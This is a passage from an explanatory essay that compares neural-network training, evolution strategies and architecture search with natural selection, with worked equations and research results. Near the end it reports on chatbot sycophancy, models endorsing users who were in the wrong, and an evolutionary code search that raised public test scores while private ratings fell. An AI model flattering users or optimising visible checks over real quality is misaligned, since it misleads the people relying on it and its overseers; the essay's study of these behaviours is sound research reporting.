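There is also a mathematical argument for the comparison with natural selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both selection and the common training methods from an equation that George Price published in 1970. That equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts.

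Suppose that a population contains several types. Each type makes up a share *q* of the population and has a trait value *z*. Let *v* be its relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's average. (The usual symbol is *w*, but here *w* stands for a network's weights.) In the next generation the type's share is *vq*, and its trait may have changed by Δ*z*. The change in the average trait is therefore

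Σ *vq*(*z* + Δ*z*) − Σ *qz* = Σ *q*(*v* − 1)*z* + Σ *qv*Δ*z*

Because *v* averages 1, the first sum on the right is the covariance of relative fitness and the trait. The second is the average change in the trait, weighted by fitness. This gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v*Δ*z*)

The first term is the change due to some types leaving more offspring than others, and the second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. In the earlier example, one bird in ten carries a variant, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that the others leave. Let *z* be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. The average fitness is 1.01, so carriers have a relative fitness of about 1.089, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.089, or about 0.009. The second term is zero because offspring copy their parents. The carriers' share therefore rises from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, as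 before.

Russell Lande's equation of 1979 describes the effect of selection on several traits at once. Let β list how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. This is the direction of selection. If fitness depends on the traits in a straight line, the covariance in the Price equation equals the table of the traits' variances and covariances, multiplied by β. Parents pass on only the heritable part of their differences, so Lande's equation uses a table *G* that contains only that part:

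Δ*z̄* = *G*β

Gradient descent has a similar form:

Δ*w* = −η∇*L*

Here −∇*L* is the direction of improvement, like β, and the step size η takes the place of *G*. Since η is a single number, it scales the movement equally in every direction. Other methods use a matrix instead. Newton's method, for example, takes shorter steps in directions where the slope changes quickly, and Frank gives its matrix the same role as the matrix of variation in a population. Many training methods also add random noise and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Frank includes both as further terms in the same equation.

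### What happens to the other trait

The resemblance to Lande's equation is closer for a network's outputs than for its weights. Let *f* be a list of the network's outputs for several inputs, and let *J* again be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. If ∇*L* now stands for the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, gradient descent changes the weights by −η*J*ᵀ∇*L*. For a small step, the outputs then change by about *J* times that amount:

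Δ*f* = −η*JJ*ᵀ∇*L* = −η*K*∇*L*

The matrix *K* = *JJ*ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight update made for one input changes the output for another. Sutton gave Patel nearly the same definition of generalisation, as the "influence of training on one state on other states".

A small example shows what the two equations share. Let *G* and *K* both be the matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. In a population of birds, this could mean that bill length and bill depth each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Suppose that selection favours longer bills and that depth makes no difference. Then β = (1, 0), and

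*G*β = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.8)

Bills become longer by 1 and deeper by 0.8, although depth did nothing for the birds.

The simplest network with the same matrix has two weights and computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Let input A be (1, 0) and input B be (0.8, 0.6). The entry of *K* that connects them is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the two diagonal entries are 1. A training step on A alone that raises the output on A by 1 raises *w*₁ by 1, so the output on B rises by 0.8, even though B was not in the training data.

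This explains how by-products can arise in both cases. The preference for likely words that led GPT-4 to write "own" for "owl" is plausibly an example, since training on ordinary sentences also changed the model's outputs on ciphers. Lengthening bills by 1 without the by-product of deepening them would require a β of about (2.78, −2.22), which means strong selection against depth. Similarly, a developer who wants to change the output on A alone has to train on B as well, to keep the output on B the same. If the matrix's off-diagonal entries were exactly 1, neither selection nor training could change one trait or output without changing the other.

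### Why a shared equation is not enough

*G* and *K* play the same part in the equations but measure different things. *G* describes heritable differences between individuals. It is zero in a population of identical clones, so selection has no effect. *K* is defined for a single network and depends on its architecture, current weights and inputs.

The Price equation shows how gradient descent differs from natural selection. If a population contains only one network, that network's relative fitness is always 1, so the first term, the covariance that measures selection, is zero. The whole effect of a training step then falls in the second term, which measures changes within a type. Frank nevertheless derives gradient descent from the first term by considering a population increasingly concentrated around its average. In the limit, the slopes of fitness across the population become a gradient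 at a single point, and another measure of geometry replaces the covariance matrix, which would shrink to zero. The mathematics is sound, but taking this limit removes the differences between individuals that selection works on.

The Price equation can describe any change in an average, whatever the cause, and Frank does not present the shared form as an empirical hypothesis. Frank also fits Bayesian updating into the scheme, along with Kalman filters, which estimate quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. A process can therefore fit the scheme without involving reproduction. The equations help predict what else will change when selection or training acts on one thing. To decide which biological process training resembles, we have to look at how the change comes about.

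### How the processes differ

*Novelty and imitation within the brain*, which looks for evolutionary processes in neural activity, holds that selection can act on any units that replicate with heritable variation, whatever they are made of, so a computer program could qualify. Ordinary training of a single network doesn't qualify, because there is no population of networks. Frank compares averaging over a batch of examples at each training step to sampling a population, but the batch consists of training data, all processed by the same network. Competition among a network's parts may be enough to give them functions, but it isn't reproduction.

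Gradient descent accumulates changes in a way that resembles a single life more than a series of generations. Each step overwrites the old weights and the next step starts from the new ones, so nothing in training corresponds to birth and death. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, contrasts evolution with the learning that animals do during their lives. The members of a generation together go through many billions of steps of learning, then die and lose what they learned.

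A close fit between a network and its training data is weak evidence that training is a form of selection. *Natural Induction* describes physical networks with springy connections that slowly give way under strain. When repeatedly disturbed, such a network gets better at settling into arrangements with less strain, even though none of its parts reproduce or die.

Another difference is that genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, whereas backpropagation computes which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. This difference affects the course of training less than one might expect. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin et al., 2020) studied a procedure that adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each weight of a network. If the loss falls, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it keeps the change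 with probability exp(−*c*Δ*L*), where *c* sets how strict the procedure is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

If the procedure kept every change, the random steps would average out to zero. It rejects only uphill steps, and it rejects steeper ones more often. For small steps, the chance of rejection is about *c*Δ*L*, and the average movement works out as

−(*c*σ²/2)∇*L*

This is gradient descent with a step size of *c*σ²/2, plus random noise. The correspondence is exact only in the limit of very small mutations, so it does not cover large mutations or the mixing of genes from two parents. Within that limit, blind and computed variation have the same average direction but require different amounts of computation. The procedure needs only one network and its latest mutant, not a large population.

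Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because chance helps decide which answers the model tries, but backpropagation computes how the weights should change.

Training also has an explicit objective, the loss or reward that developers write down. In the wild, nobody chooses what raises fitness, and it changes with the weather, the predators and the other members of the species. But having an objective does not rule out selection, since pigeon breeders have one and still practice selection. Sutton told Patel that the arrival of AI is a transition from replicators to designed things, whose makers understand how they work. By that standard, today's networks are only partly designed, because developers choose the objective but cannot yet explain most of what training produces.

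The most important difference is that one network persists throughout training. Bergman and Beehner's sieves sort stones without shaping them, whereas gradient descent shapes one network and has no others to sort. In this respect training resembles development, and Kaznatcheev and Kording's classification describes the process better. Zador and Karpathy can still be right that pretraining, as a form of development, supplies abilities that animals get from evolution. Saphra's argument that a model's history explains its structure is compatible with this classification, because that history belongs to a single network.

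### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are training methods that use a population. Ingo Rechenberg's original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions use all the offspring to decide how to change the parent. In 2017, Tim Salimans and co-authors at OpenAI trained networks this way to play Atari games, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. The networks had at most a few million weights, and most researchers assumed random search would be hopeless for the billions of weights in a language model.

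Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could work. In each round they made 30 copies of a language model and added a small random number to every weight of each copy. They then scored the copies on a set of problems and changed the parent's weights by

Δ*w* = (α/*N*) Σ *Zᵢεᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of copies, *εᵢ* lists the random numbers for copy *i* before scaling, *Zᵢ* is how many standard deviations that copy's score lies above or below the average, and α sets the step size. The new parent moves towards the random changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. The procedure then discards all 30 copies and makes new ones.

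Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10 to 60.5 per cent, whereas the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 per cent. Evolution strategies also did better on the six other models in the study. The researchers used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model, but tuned those for reinforcement learning separately for each.

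Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that evolution strategies do not work like natural selection, even though the method has random variation, a population and scores that resemble fitness. They tracked how many of the altered copies of a model did better than their parent. Some did early in training, but later none did, and the parent kept improving anyway. This happened in language models learning Sudoku and Countdown, and in an image classifier with only 60,000 weights.

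Their explanation depends on a property of spaces with very many dimensions, in which random changes of this kind all have almost the same length. Once a model has become good at a task, moving any such distance away from its current weights does harm. Let *P* be this penalty. If |*g*| is how steeply the reward rises in its best direction, and *u* is how far a copy's random change happens to point that way, the copy's reward is roughly

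*R*(copy) ≈ *R*(parent) + σ|*g*|*u* − *P*

where σ is the size of the random changes. When *P* is large, every copy does worse than the parent. But *P* is nearly the same for all of them, so it cancels out when the procedure compares each copy with the average. The remaining differences between scores come largely from *u*, which shows which way to go.

Averaging then reduces the random part of the step. In the simplified case that Dailey and colleagues analyse, a single random change in a model with 7 billion weights has a sideways component about 84,000 times as long as its useful one. Averaging over 30 copies reduces that ratio by a factor of √30, to about 15,000. With their settings, the step is also about 1/11 as long as each random change. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the penalty for the step is about 1/120 of the penalty for each copy.

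Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dailey and colleagues made the random changes smaller, more copies did better than their parent, but training made much less progress. In the other, they used only the change from the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but less than when they averaged over all the copies.

If natural selection had only these offspring to work with, the next generation would consist of some of them, each worse than its parent. Evolution strategies discard every copy and create the next parent by combining 30 random changes, subtracting some of them, whereas no animal inherits the opposite of an unsuccessful relative's traits. Evolution strategies use the population to measure which direction to move in.

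This fits the mathematics, because the random changes are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. They therefore correspond to a *G* that treats all directions alike, as the step size η does in gradient descent. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that the update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights grows, provided that the random changes shrink fast enough. They also trained a small language model from random weights without backpropagation, using populations of up to 1,048,576. Its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for an ordinary transformer trained with backpropagation, though the two models also differed in architecture.

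The number of copies the method needs depends on the task. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining required large populations. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) argue that a population of one or two can be enough for fine-tuning. Earlier studies had succeeded with one when the reward was a graded measure of how probable the right answers were, but often needed about 30 when each answer was scored as right or wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring, two copies often tie, and a tie gives no information about which way to move. Cho and Han also found that the usual way of rescaling the scores can by itself make training with two copies fail. Because the method sometimes works with a single copy, it can't depend on competition between copies.

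*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes something closer to selection, because some variants persist at the expense of others. In its method, 8 or 16 language models train side by side with different training settings. At intervals, some models replace others and settings mutate. The run with 16 models explored about 1.8 times as many combinations of settings as the run with 8, and reached higher accuracy on a set of puzzles. A replacement that copies a trained model also passes on what that model has learned, as fine-tuning does.

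### A genome for a network

Copying all of a network's weights also avoids a restriction on evolution that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome can hold about one gigabyte of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain, and Zador suspects that the restriction is useful because it favours rules that work in many situations.

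In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built an artificial genome for an image classifier. They gave each neuron in the classifier a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. This small network acted as the genome because it could generate every weight of the classifier.

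They trained the two networks in alternation. The classifier learned its task for a few steps, and the small network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. The researchers then generated a new classifier from the small network and repeated the process. Over many rounds, this favoured solutions that performed well and could pass through the bottleneck.

For handwritten digits, the classifier had about 600,000 weights and the genome about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. A generated classifier recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training, compared with 10 per cent for one with random weights and 98 per cent for one fully trained without a genome. Even with a 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the ability depended on how the genome arranged the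 weights and not just on their typical sizes. On a harder task with colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent accuracy before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

The results give only limited support to the idea that a bottleneck produces more general rules. The compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. In another test, a network learned to read house numbers faster when the genome for photographs generated just its first one or two layers than when it received direct copies of those layers. When the genome generated the last layers instead, the network learned more slowly than one that started from random weights.

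Shuvaev and colleagues describe the classifier's training as learning and the genome's as evolution, but they used gradient descent for both because it was more efficient. The experiment therefore shows that a short genome can encode a working ability, at least when the compression is far milder than the brain's, but not that blind mutation and selection could find such a genome. In a separate simulation, they made an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood depend on its performance. Within several dozen generations, individuals with high innate ability replaced those that had to learn everything.

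The bottleneck supports Patel's objection to Karpathy, because a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model receives every weight rather than just rules for building a network. Pretraining can therefore give a model the kind of head start that animals get from evolution without having to compress it into general rules.

### Stage by stage

The usual stages of training, and the alternatives that use populations, resemble different biological processes.

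| Kind of training | Population | Source of changes | What the next step or generation receives | Closest biological process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None; one network | Computed from the gradient | All the weights | Development, though it supplies abilities that animals get from evolution |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | None; one network | Computed from the gradient | All the weights | Development guided by a model to copy, as in a sparrow's song |
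| Reinforcement learning | Several answers from one network | Random choice of answers, then a computed change in the weights | All the weights | Trial-and-error learning within one life |
| Evolution strategies | Temporary altered copies | Random changes to the weights | The parent's weights plus a weighted average of the changes | None closely; random variation as in evolution, but a step like gradient descent |
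| Population-based training | Several lasting networks | Mutated settings, with ordinary training in between | The weights and settings of the members that remain | Selection, with inheritance of acquired characteristics |

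## Architecture search as evolution with learning inside it

In most of the training methods compared so far, a developer fixes the network's design and training changes the weights. Architecture search lets a program change the design as well. It comes closer than ordinary training to natural selection among animals that learn, because an outer loop varies designs and keeps some of them, while an inner loop trains a network of each design to test the design.

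Let *a* stand for a design and *w* for the weights of a network with that design. Let *T*(*w*, *a*) be the network's loss on its training examples, and *V*(*w*, *a*) its loss on validation examples, which the program holds back from training. In the notation of *DARTS* (2018), slightly simplified, the task is to

choose *a* to minimise *V*(*w*∗(*a*), *a*), where *w*∗(*a*) is the *w* that minimises *T*(*w*, *a*)

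In practice, *w*∗(*a*) means the weights that limited training finds for design *a*. The design corresponds to an animal's genes, training to learning during its lifetime, and low validation loss to high fitness. If the program passes on *a* but discards *w*∗(*a*), a network's offspring inherit nothing it has learned. This reproduces the barrier between an animal's body and its germ line.

### Regularised evolution, step by step

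*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known search of this kind, which looked for networks that classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers fixed the outer structure as a stack of repeated modules called cells, and the program searched only the wiring inside two types of cell. Each cell combines pairs of earlier results five times, using operations from a short list of filters and averages.

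The program began by training and scoring 100 random designs. It then repeated the following cycle:

1. Draw 25 designs at random from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent's design and change it at random, usually by replacing one operation or reconnecting one input.
3. Train the child from scratch for 25 passes through the data and measure its accuracy on 5,000 held-back images.
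4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest member, however good it is.

This is strong selection. If all 25 draws are independent, the best of the 100 designs has a 1 − 0.99²⁵ chance, or about 22 per cent, of being among them. Each design stays in the population for 100 cycles, so one that remained the best throughout would have about 22 children. One that remained tenth would have about two, and one that remained in the middle of the ranking would almost certainly have none.

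Training is noisy, so a mediocre design can score well once by luck. If the search removed only the worst networks, a lucky one could stay for the whole search and produce many offspring. When the search removes the oldest instead, every network eventually goes, and a design can last only through copies that train well again. Real and colleagues think this is why removal by age usually gave better results in their smaller tests. It also did better in an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty.

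Each full search trained 20,000 networks, which took 450 graphics processors (GPUs) about a week. Five searches used evolution, five used random designs, and five used reinforcement learning, in which another network learns to propose designs. Evolution found accurate designs soonest. Reinforcement learning eventually matched its accuracy, but with networks that needed more computation. Both beat random search. An enlarged version of one evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, classified 83.9 per cent of images correctly on the much harder ImageNet test, a record at the time.

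### Learning that guides evolution without being inherited

A much older simulation shows how learning can affect an outer loop that never receives what was learned. The animals in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) have 20 possible brain connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each connection has a gene with one of three values: 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (set by learning). An animal learns by trying random settings for its question marks, up to 1,000 times, and the sooner it finds the useful arrangement, the more offspring it tends to have. Its offspring can inherit the question marks but not the settings it learned.

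Without learning, evolution would have to find one arrangement among 2²⁰, or about a million, and an animal with 19 correct connections would do no better than one with none. Learning rewards near misses. If an animal has *k* question marks and all its other genes are correct, the probability that it succeeds within 1,000 tries is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of success is about 0.1 per cent with 20 question marks and 62 per cent with 10. With five, success is almost certain and takes 32 tries on average. Selection can therefore favour correct genes a few at a time. There is little selection pressure to replace the last question marks, because learning fills them in so quickly.

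*How to Shift Bias* reports fitness on a scale from 1, for an animal that never succeeds, to 20, for an animal born with the right arrangement. After 50 generations of 1,000 animals, average fitness was about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Its importance is disputed. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) describes the acceleration as an illusion with computational roots. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) ran the same model until the whole population had identical genes, and found that learning made the population about a million times more likely to end up with the correct ones. That supports the effect in this model, but Hinton and Nowlan had chosen an extreme case, and they conceded that learning helps little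 if evolution could already improve a trait by small steps.

Architecture search resembles Hinton and Nowlan's extreme case in that most designs are nearly useless with random weights, and training brings out the differences between them. But it lacks the other half of the Baldwin effect, in which genes take over what animals used to learn. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, genes and learning set the same connections, so evolution can replace a connection left to learning (a question mark) with a correct fixed one (a 1). The designs in regularised evolution contain no weights, so a network's descendants can become easier to train but can't inherit the trained weights.

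### Passing on trained weights

For an animal to pass on what it has learned, some process would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the learned trait, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that this is usually very hard to compute. An architecture search program can avoid the problem by copying a network's trained weights along with its design.

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier search that started from single-layer networks. The program repeatedly picked two networks from a population of about 1,000, removed the less accurate one and made an altered copy of the other. The copy kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape had not changed. The best network reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a run without inherited weights reached 92.2 per cent in the same time. In *Lamarckian Evolution of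 Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a search with inherited weights used a quarter as much training as one without them and still did better on CIFAR-10, but it gained little on easier tasks.

Inherited weights make a design's fitness harder to interpret, because a child may score well due to its ancestors' long training rather than its own design. One of the "mutations" in the 2017 search left the design unchanged and only continued training. Regularised evolution avoids this problem by training every child from scratch.

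Population-based training, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), also passes on weights, but it normally varies the training settings, not the architecture. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticises the method as greedy. Good schedules set by hand often keep the step size large for much of training, whereas competition, like natural selection, favours immediate gains, which can leave the networks worse off at the end.

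### Sharing weights and replacing selection

Training every candidate separately takes a lot of computation. A 2018 method called ENAS reduced it from thousands of GPU-days to about one by having all candidates share a set of weights. The program trains these weights in one design for a while, then continues training them in the next. The candidates therefore no longer learn separately, and the program evaluates each design using weights that other designs helped to shape.

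Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested whether shared weights still identify the best designs in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. In one experiment, they trained each of 32 small recurrent networks separately ten times to establish a true ranking. They compared it with the ranking from shared weights using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

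The result was −0.004, so the two rankings were unrelated. For a set of image networks, τ was 0.195, which means that ranking with shared weights put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Selecting architectures on such scores therefore mostly means selecting on noise.

*DARTS* goes further and has no population at all. It builds one large network in which every place that needs an operation contains all the possible ones, and mixes their outputs:

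output = Σ *pᵢoᵢ*(*x*), with *pᵢ* = exp(α*ᵢ*) / Σ exp(α*ⱼ*)

Here *oᵢ*(*x*) is the output of operation *i*, and α*ᵢ* is an adjustable number that determines its share. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Gradient descent alternates between changing the weights to lower the training loss and changing the α values to lower the validation loss. At the end, the program keeps only the operation with the largest share in each place.

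Nothing in *DARTS* reproduces. It also never finds *w*∗(*a*) for any one design, because it approximates the inner loop with a single gradient step, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. *DARTS* solves the same kind of problem as regularised evolution, but its procedure is ordinary training applied to a larger set of numbers.

### What a design can do without training

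A searched architecture normally makes a network easy to train but gives it no behaviour of its own. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) removed the inner learning loop and searched for architectures that work without learned weights. They had in mind animals such as ducklings, which can swim and feed themselves soon after hatching.

They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with six values of it, from −2 to 2. Designs that did well on average, with few connections, became parents. Children differed from them by an added neuron, an added connection or a different response function in one neuron. One task was to swing a pole upright from a moving cart and balance it there. These are the average scores of the best evolved design and of an ordinary hand-made one:

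| Weights | Evolved design | Hand-made design |
|---|---|---|
| A different random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single value for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| Every weight trained | 932 | 918 |

When all connections shared one random weight, the evolved design already had much of the skill, while the hand-made design had none. The same method produced a classifier that recognised about 92 per cent of handwritten digits. But the evolved design did badly when each connection had its own random weight. Gaier and Ha explain that it relies on consistent relations between its connections, particularly in their signs. The behaviour is therefore innate only if the rule that all weights are equal counts as part of the inheritance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found useful smaller networks inside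 large ones whose weights were all different and random, but each worked only with its original random weights.

These results show that evolved wiring can encode a simple behaviour, but not that the cells in AmoebaNet-A encode one, because the search that produced them never scored an untrained network.

### The objection from random search

Random search often did nearly as well as the sophisticated methods, which suggests that evolution in the outer loop contributed less than its results implied. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared them. Its simplest method drew designs at random, stopped training the weaker ones early and kept the best. This gave an error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89 for ENAS. The paper also combined random search with shared weights to find a network that predicts words in newspaper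 text. That network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for *DARTS*, although a second run reached only 56.5.

Yu and colleagues used a weaker baseline, in which they trained a single random design without comparing it with others. On CIFAR-10, such designs averaged about 96.4 per cent accuracy, while the designs from three leading search methods averaged between 96.6 and 96.9. On the newspaper text, the random designs did better on average than two of the three methods.

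These comparisons remove different parts of evolution. Li and Talwalkar's random search still has selection, since it keeps the best of many designs, but no design descends from another. The single random draw has neither selection nor descent. If even that does well, much of the credit belongs to the people who decided which designs the program could consider. Yang, Esperanca and Carlucci (2019) similarly found that the hand-designed outer structure and the training tricks mattered more than the operations the search had chosen. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2022) adds that a better score often leaves it unclear what the search discovered.

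The objection is strongest for narrow search spaces and shared weights. When Yu and colleagues trained candidate image networks separately, the search methods clearly beat random draws. Regularised evolution also beat random search in the five repeated comparisons. The 2017 search allowed a far wider range of designs, and switching off selection lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 87.3 per cent. That control was not entirely fair, because its networks tended to be small and used about 450 times less computation in the same running time. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, also reports that random search does surprisingly well across studies, but not in some large spaces. People's choice of the space seems to explain most of the final accuracy in narrow searches, while selection and descent matter more as the space widens.

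### When a language model proposes the changes

Newer searches replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs, has language models alter some of the better ones, and scores the results automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection". People still largely define what counts as success. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

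ASI-Arch applied the approach to network designs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that it ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of cheaper substitutes for the attention used in transformers. For each experiment, a language model received one of the ten best designs so far to modify, four others for comparison, and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human papers. The program then trained the new design as a small network and calculated

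fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

The function σ reduces the effect of large improvements so that no single measure dominates. The judge, another language model, rates qualities such as novelty and elegance. Selection therefore depends partly on taste, as it does when people breed pigeons.

In the small-scale experiments, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs passed the tests for beating DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers tested about 150 of these in larger networks and counted 105 as better than existing designs. The best scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher. Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, and it attributed 51.7 per cent of the ideas to the human literature.

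Searches since then have needed fewer trials. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) found its best design after 63 evaluations and tested it successfully in networks with 1.3 billion weights. The design adds a second memory to a network and has it learn first, so that the original memory only has to correct the remaining error. A random edit would be very unlikely to produce this change. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the value of investigation directly in *AgenticEvolve*, a system that searches for programs and equations. Its language-model agents can run experiments on a candidate before submitting it for scoring. Without these experiments, the search produced worse programs and recovered fewer correct equations.

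### What is left of blind variation

Variation is blind if a change's usefulness does not make it more likely to arise. Mutations in regularised evolution are blind within the space that people chose, but a language model's proposals clearly are not. The Price equation can measure the difference. When it is applied to the designs' scores, its first term is the gain from choosing good parents, and its second is the average effect of the changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen parents score 2 points above the population's average. If random changes lower the score by 1.5 points on average, the next generation gains only 0.5. If a language model's changes raise it by 0.5 on average, the gain is 2.5, a fifth of which comes from the proposals rather than selection.

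Language models still can't reliably tell which proposal will work, so selection still matters. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 searches on mathematical and programming problems rather than network designs. Each search ran for 100 rounds, but the best program typically descended from the starting one in only four to six steps, so most of the effort went into branches that didn't lead to it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search. The most common edit was to adjust a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score.

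Informed variation can also narrow a search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that a network search improved more slowly at first when the language model had a smaller role in planning the changes, but made larger gains later. The paper attributes the later gains to escaping the model's prior bias. Variation informed by the literature starts near good designs and tends to stay there, so it can miss designs that experts would advise against but blind variation would sometimes try.

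The objection from random search applies to these systems in a new form. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 search strategies with equal budgets, in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline. The human contribution has partly moved from the list of allowed operations to the papers the language model draws on, but some of it remains in the search space. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) lets a model write code for a network's blocks, but only within a fixed outer structure.

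### What a search log can answer

A complete search log lists every design, its parent, its score and how many children it had. Researchers can use it to answer Tinbergen's question about the evolution of designs more fully than they can for designs made by people, because published papers rarely record failed designs and often leave it unclear which earlier work supplied an idea. The unit of inheritance in a search is the encoded design, but Kaznatcheev and Kording could not identify the unit in the history of human design.

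A log can also help answer the question about function, in the sense of a selected effect. ReLU may have spread through published papers because it worked better or because researchers copied famous laboratories. In an automated search, reputation plays no part unless a judge or proposer brings it in, and researchers can rerun the search with selection switched off. In the regularised evolution experiments, evolved designs fed unusually many internal results directly into a cell's output, with an average three standard deviations above that of random designs. This trait appeared in every experiment, so it did not depend on one lucky ancestor. The researchers then trained networks that differed in the trait, and accuracy rose with the number of connections. These results are good evidence that selection favoured the trait because it improved accuracy.

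The selected effect may not be the one the researchers wanted. Real and colleagues suspect that their search also favoured fast networks, even though speed was not part of the score, because a network that finishes training sooner can become a parent sooner. Pelleriti and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in programming contests, where selection uses only the public tests. On one problem, a search raised its public score while its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points, so passing the public tests no longer indicated a good solution.

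Scores alone don't show how a design works (mechanism) or how a network of that design acquires its behaviour during training (development). Answering those questions requires experiments on the networks and saved checkpoints. A search log also starts with whatever people put into the search, so it doesn't show why convolutions were on the list of operations, or why a language model had learned to suggest them. The explanation for both is still in the history of human design.

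## Flattery in chatbots explained four ways, and the feedback from behaviour to training

Chatbots often agree with users and praise them more than the facts justify, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Chatbots are trained partly on scores that come from people's approval, or from a model that predicts it, and people tend to approve of answers that support their views.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as flattery only when a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified, since agreement is often appropriate. Such agreement is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in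 the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

### Agreement and praise inside the model

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for sycophancy, researchers collect sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and subtract one set's average activations from the other's:

*v* = average *h*(sycophantic) − average *h*(not sycophantic)

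Strengthening this direction while the model runs makes sycophancy more common, and weakening it makes sycophancy less common. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), Chen and co-authors automated this method in 2025 so that researchers could monitor the trait as well as change it.

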